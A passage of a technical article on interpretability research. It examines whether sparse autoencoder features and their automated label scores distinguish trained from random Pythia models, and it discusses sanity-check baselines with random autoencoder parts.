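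Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights of the layers | Input vector for a token such as "ing" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Learned, the same every time |
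| Step 0 | The model's random starting weights | Random, the same every time |
| Re-randomised | New random weights with the trained weights' mean and variance | Random, the same every time |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | As above | Learned, the same every time |
| Control | Trained | New random noise at every occurrence |

For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features. Llama 3.1 70B labelled the features and then scored the labels by fuzzing, which tests whether it can tell if the right tokens are marked in a snippet. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked snippet above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

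### Scores with and without training

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. Heap and colleagues also published 16 randomly sampled features for each version of this model. The features' average scores are 0.85 for the trained version, 0.84 for step 0, 0.87 for both re-randomised versions and 0.49 for the control. These samples are too small to rank the trained and random versions, but the control clearly scores lower.

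In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and this gap narrowed as the models grew. Scores rose with model size for every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger autoencoders have more specific features, which makes the scorer's task easier. Their autoencoders had 64 features for every number in the activation vector, so they grew with the model. On Pythia-160M, however, changing the number of features by a factor of eight did not change how the versions ranked, so autoencoder size may not fully explain the narrower gap.

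Several of the published step-0 features have labels about suffixes:

| Step-0 feature | Label, shortened | Words in the examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10058, layer 4 | The suffix "-vers" | levers, covers, relievers, subversive | 0.835 |
| 10058, layer 12 | The suffix "ier" | busier, easier, wealthier, Didier | 0.794 |
| 10064, layer 12 | The suffix "-ster" | mobster, gangster, pollster, hamster | 0.933 |
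| 10058, layer 28 | "old", usually as a suffix | 44-year-old, age-old, Bartholdy, Euromold | 0.971 |

English has no suffix "-vers". In "covers", these letters are the end of the stem plus the plural "-s", and in "subversive" they are in the middle of the word. "Ster" is a suffix in "gangster" but not in "hamster". Each of the four features is probably a token feature, and the explainer labelled its token a suffix because the token often ends a word.

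A token feature such as "ier" can easily look grammatical. An explainer given only "busier", "easier" and "wealthier" could reasonably label it "comparative adjectives", although the network has not been trained on any text.

Some labels scored well even though they don't fit the published examples. The label for feature 10379 in layer 24 of the step-0 network is about past-tense verb forms and scored 0.923, but all five examples contain "Sant", as in "Santorini". The label may describe weaker activations that the examples leave out.

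### Why a random network has a feature for "ing"

A random network gives "ing" an input vector that has nothing to do with grammar, but it uses the same vector every time. Each layer then adds its output to the vector it receives, so the token's own vector remains part of the activation. Write e for the input vector of "ing" and r for everything that varies with the context. If a layer multiplies the activation by a random matrix W, the result is

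W(e + r) = We + Wr

The part We is the same for every "ing", so an autoencoder can learn it as a feature's direction. This is useful because "ing" is a frequent token. Even if the language model is untrained, the feature fires on "ing", the explainer recognises the ending, and the scorer can predict where the feature fires.

The control supports this explanation. It keeps the trained weights, but its labels score no better than guesses because the noise leaves "ing" without a consistent vector. Consistent input vectors therefore matter more for the score than trained weights do. However, the noise also stops the trained layers from recognising the context, so the control cannot show what those layers add on normal text.

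Real layers combine matrix multiplications with nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues also tested a small random network with a ReLU step. They gave it artificial vectors, each built from a few active features, and Gaussian noise without this structure. Autoencoders needed far fewer active features to rebuild the artificial vectors than the noise, but the difference was much smaller after both had passed through the random network. Random layers may therefore create some apparent features as well as preserve those in the input. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in random language models, but preservation alone could explain a feature for "ing".

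### Token distribution entropy

Because the scores were so similar, Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. Token distribution entropy uses the examples from which the explainer wrote the label. If p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A feature with all its activation on "ing" has an entropy of 0 bits. If a feature activates equally on eight tokens, each p_t is 1/8 and the entropy is 3 bits. A feature with 70% of its activation on "ing" and 10% each on "hing", " king" and " going" has an entropy of about 1.36 bits. The published values for individual features lie between 0 and 0.74, which suggests that Heap and colleagues rescaled them. These values are therefore useful only for comparison with one another.

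Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent properties that many different tokens share, but stayed low in the random models. The 16 published features for each version of Pythia-6.9B follow the same pattern. Each number in the table is an average over eight features.

| Version | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 |
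|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Step 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Re-randomised | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

In the later layers of this small sample, the random versions have higher label scores than the trained one. Their features are simpler, and a feature that fires on one token is easy to label. A more complex feature can score lower, as feature 120367 in layer 28 of the trained version does. All five of its published examples mention the company Procter & Gamble, but the explainer labelled it as responding to word fragments, and that label scored only 0.713.

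Entropy and label score are more informative together than separately. In the random versions, features with higher entropy, meaning they responded to more tokens, tended to have lower label scores. This relationship was weaker in the trained version, where some features had both high entropy and high scores. The control's features also had high entropy, but their labels scored no better than chance.

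A feature can have high entropy without being abstract, and Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is only an indirect measure. A feature that fires equally on eight tokens ending in "ing" has an entropy of 3 bits, the same as one that fires equally on eight words for grief. Low entropy can also be misleading. The Pythia feature that came to fire on "firm" only when it means a company could have an entropy of zero, even though the feature depends on context.

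High entropy in a word-ending feature could still be evidence of training. A random network gives "ing", "hing" and " going" unrelated input vectors, so nothing in those vectors would lead the network to group them. This argument is weaker for the version that keeps the trained embeddings, because those vectors may already reflect spelling.

### Evidence that training adds features

Bricken and colleagues had earlier compared trained and random versions of their one-layer model, and there the label scores did distinguish the two. The random network had many features for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and the full stop. Other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers found no sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone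 would.

The two studies' findings are closer than they first appear. Both found token features in random networks, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in small models. The results may also differ because Bricken and colleagues studied the output of the model's neurons, while Heap and colleagues studied the full activation vector. That vector still contains the token's input vector, so token features should be easier to find there, even without training.

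Heap and colleagues also discuss a 2024 study of chess models by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because rare units of text often correspond to concepts. For example, the word "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so a feature that only detects its tokens seems to represent something. The same is true of a suffix such as "-ster", but a knight fork in chess need not be rare or correspond to any single input.

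Heap and colleagues leave open whether autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones. They also allow that an autoencoder may describe a random network faithfully, since even a random network preserves structure in its input. On this view, "fires on the token 'ster'" is a true description of a step-0 feature, but it would be a mistake to infer from it that the network learned a suffix.

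### Random parts in the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the language model trained and makes part of the autoencoder random instead. Its main tests use layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and autoencoders with about 74,000 features. There are three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change, but training still adjusts when each feature fires.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, and training can change them only as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
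- The frozen encoder uses fixed random directions to determine when features fire, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features from each autoencoder, using up to 15 top-activating examples for each feature. It then scored each label by detection, which meant using the label to predict which of 100 snippets activated the feature. Half of the snippets did. For BatchTopK, a version of TopK that applies its limit across a batch of tokens, average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

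The study also measured how well each autoencoder reconstructed the activations, how well its best single feature identified a property such as sentiment, and how well its features could change one fact about a subject without changing others. These are the BatchTopK results:

| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
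| Identifying a property | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Changing one fact | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The study overstates its conclusion that its baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Its main comparison uses the frozen decoder's result for identifying properties and the soft-frozen decoder's result for changing facts, but no single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. Across the models and layers tested, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for identifying properties and 20 of 30 for changing facts. The label scores come from a single training run.

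The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 reduces that component to about 0.31. Explained variance then fell to 0.69, but the scores for identifying properties and changing facts fell only slightly, to 0.64 and 0.68. This is better evidence that those two tests are not very sensitive to the directions.

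The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for labels, because labels usually describe when a feature fires. About 30% of its features had label scores above 0.7, so a random direction can produce a feature with a good label, though most random directions did not. Gemma was still trained, so related tokens probably have similar activation vectors, and a random direction can pick out a group of related tokens by chance.

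The same study tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. The recovered features were mainly the most common ones. An autoencoder could therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with a feature for a common fragment such as "ing" while missing a rarer grammatical property.

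### What a high score for a suffix label shows

If the label "the suffix -ing" scores 0.93, the feature probably fires in a consistent pattern that the label helps to predict. The control's scores are near 0.5, so the explainer and scorer do not produce high scores for every feature. But the step-0 "-ster" feature also scores 0.93, so the score does not show that the network learned a suffix, or that the feature responds to more than one token.

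A random network can imitate some readings of a suffix feature better than others:

| Reading | Could a random network have such a feature? |
|---|---|
| Token feature for "ing" | Yes, because the token always has the same input vector |
| Word-ending feature for "-ing" | Unlikely across many tokens, unless the network keeps trained input vectors |
| Feature for progressive verbs | Unlikely across varied contexts, though a feature might detect a particular word before "ing" |
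| Output feature for "ing" | It could promote the token, but not as part of a useful prediction |

The third row matters for the word list proposed for feature 18298. Attention with random weights still mixes information from earlier tokens into the activation, so the vector for "ing" in "She is OK-ing" differs from the one in "The OK-ing". A difference between these two phrases would therefore not be enough to show that the network had learned grammar.

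Researchers could run the same words through a trained Pythia model and its step-0 version, with a separate autoencoder for each. If both autoencoders have a feature that fires on the separate token "ing", the token is enough to explain that feature. If only the trained model's feature also fires on " going" and " eating", training has probably connected the different tokens. Ablating the feature can test whether the model uses that connection, but only in the trained model, because a random network predicts text very poorly with or without the feature.
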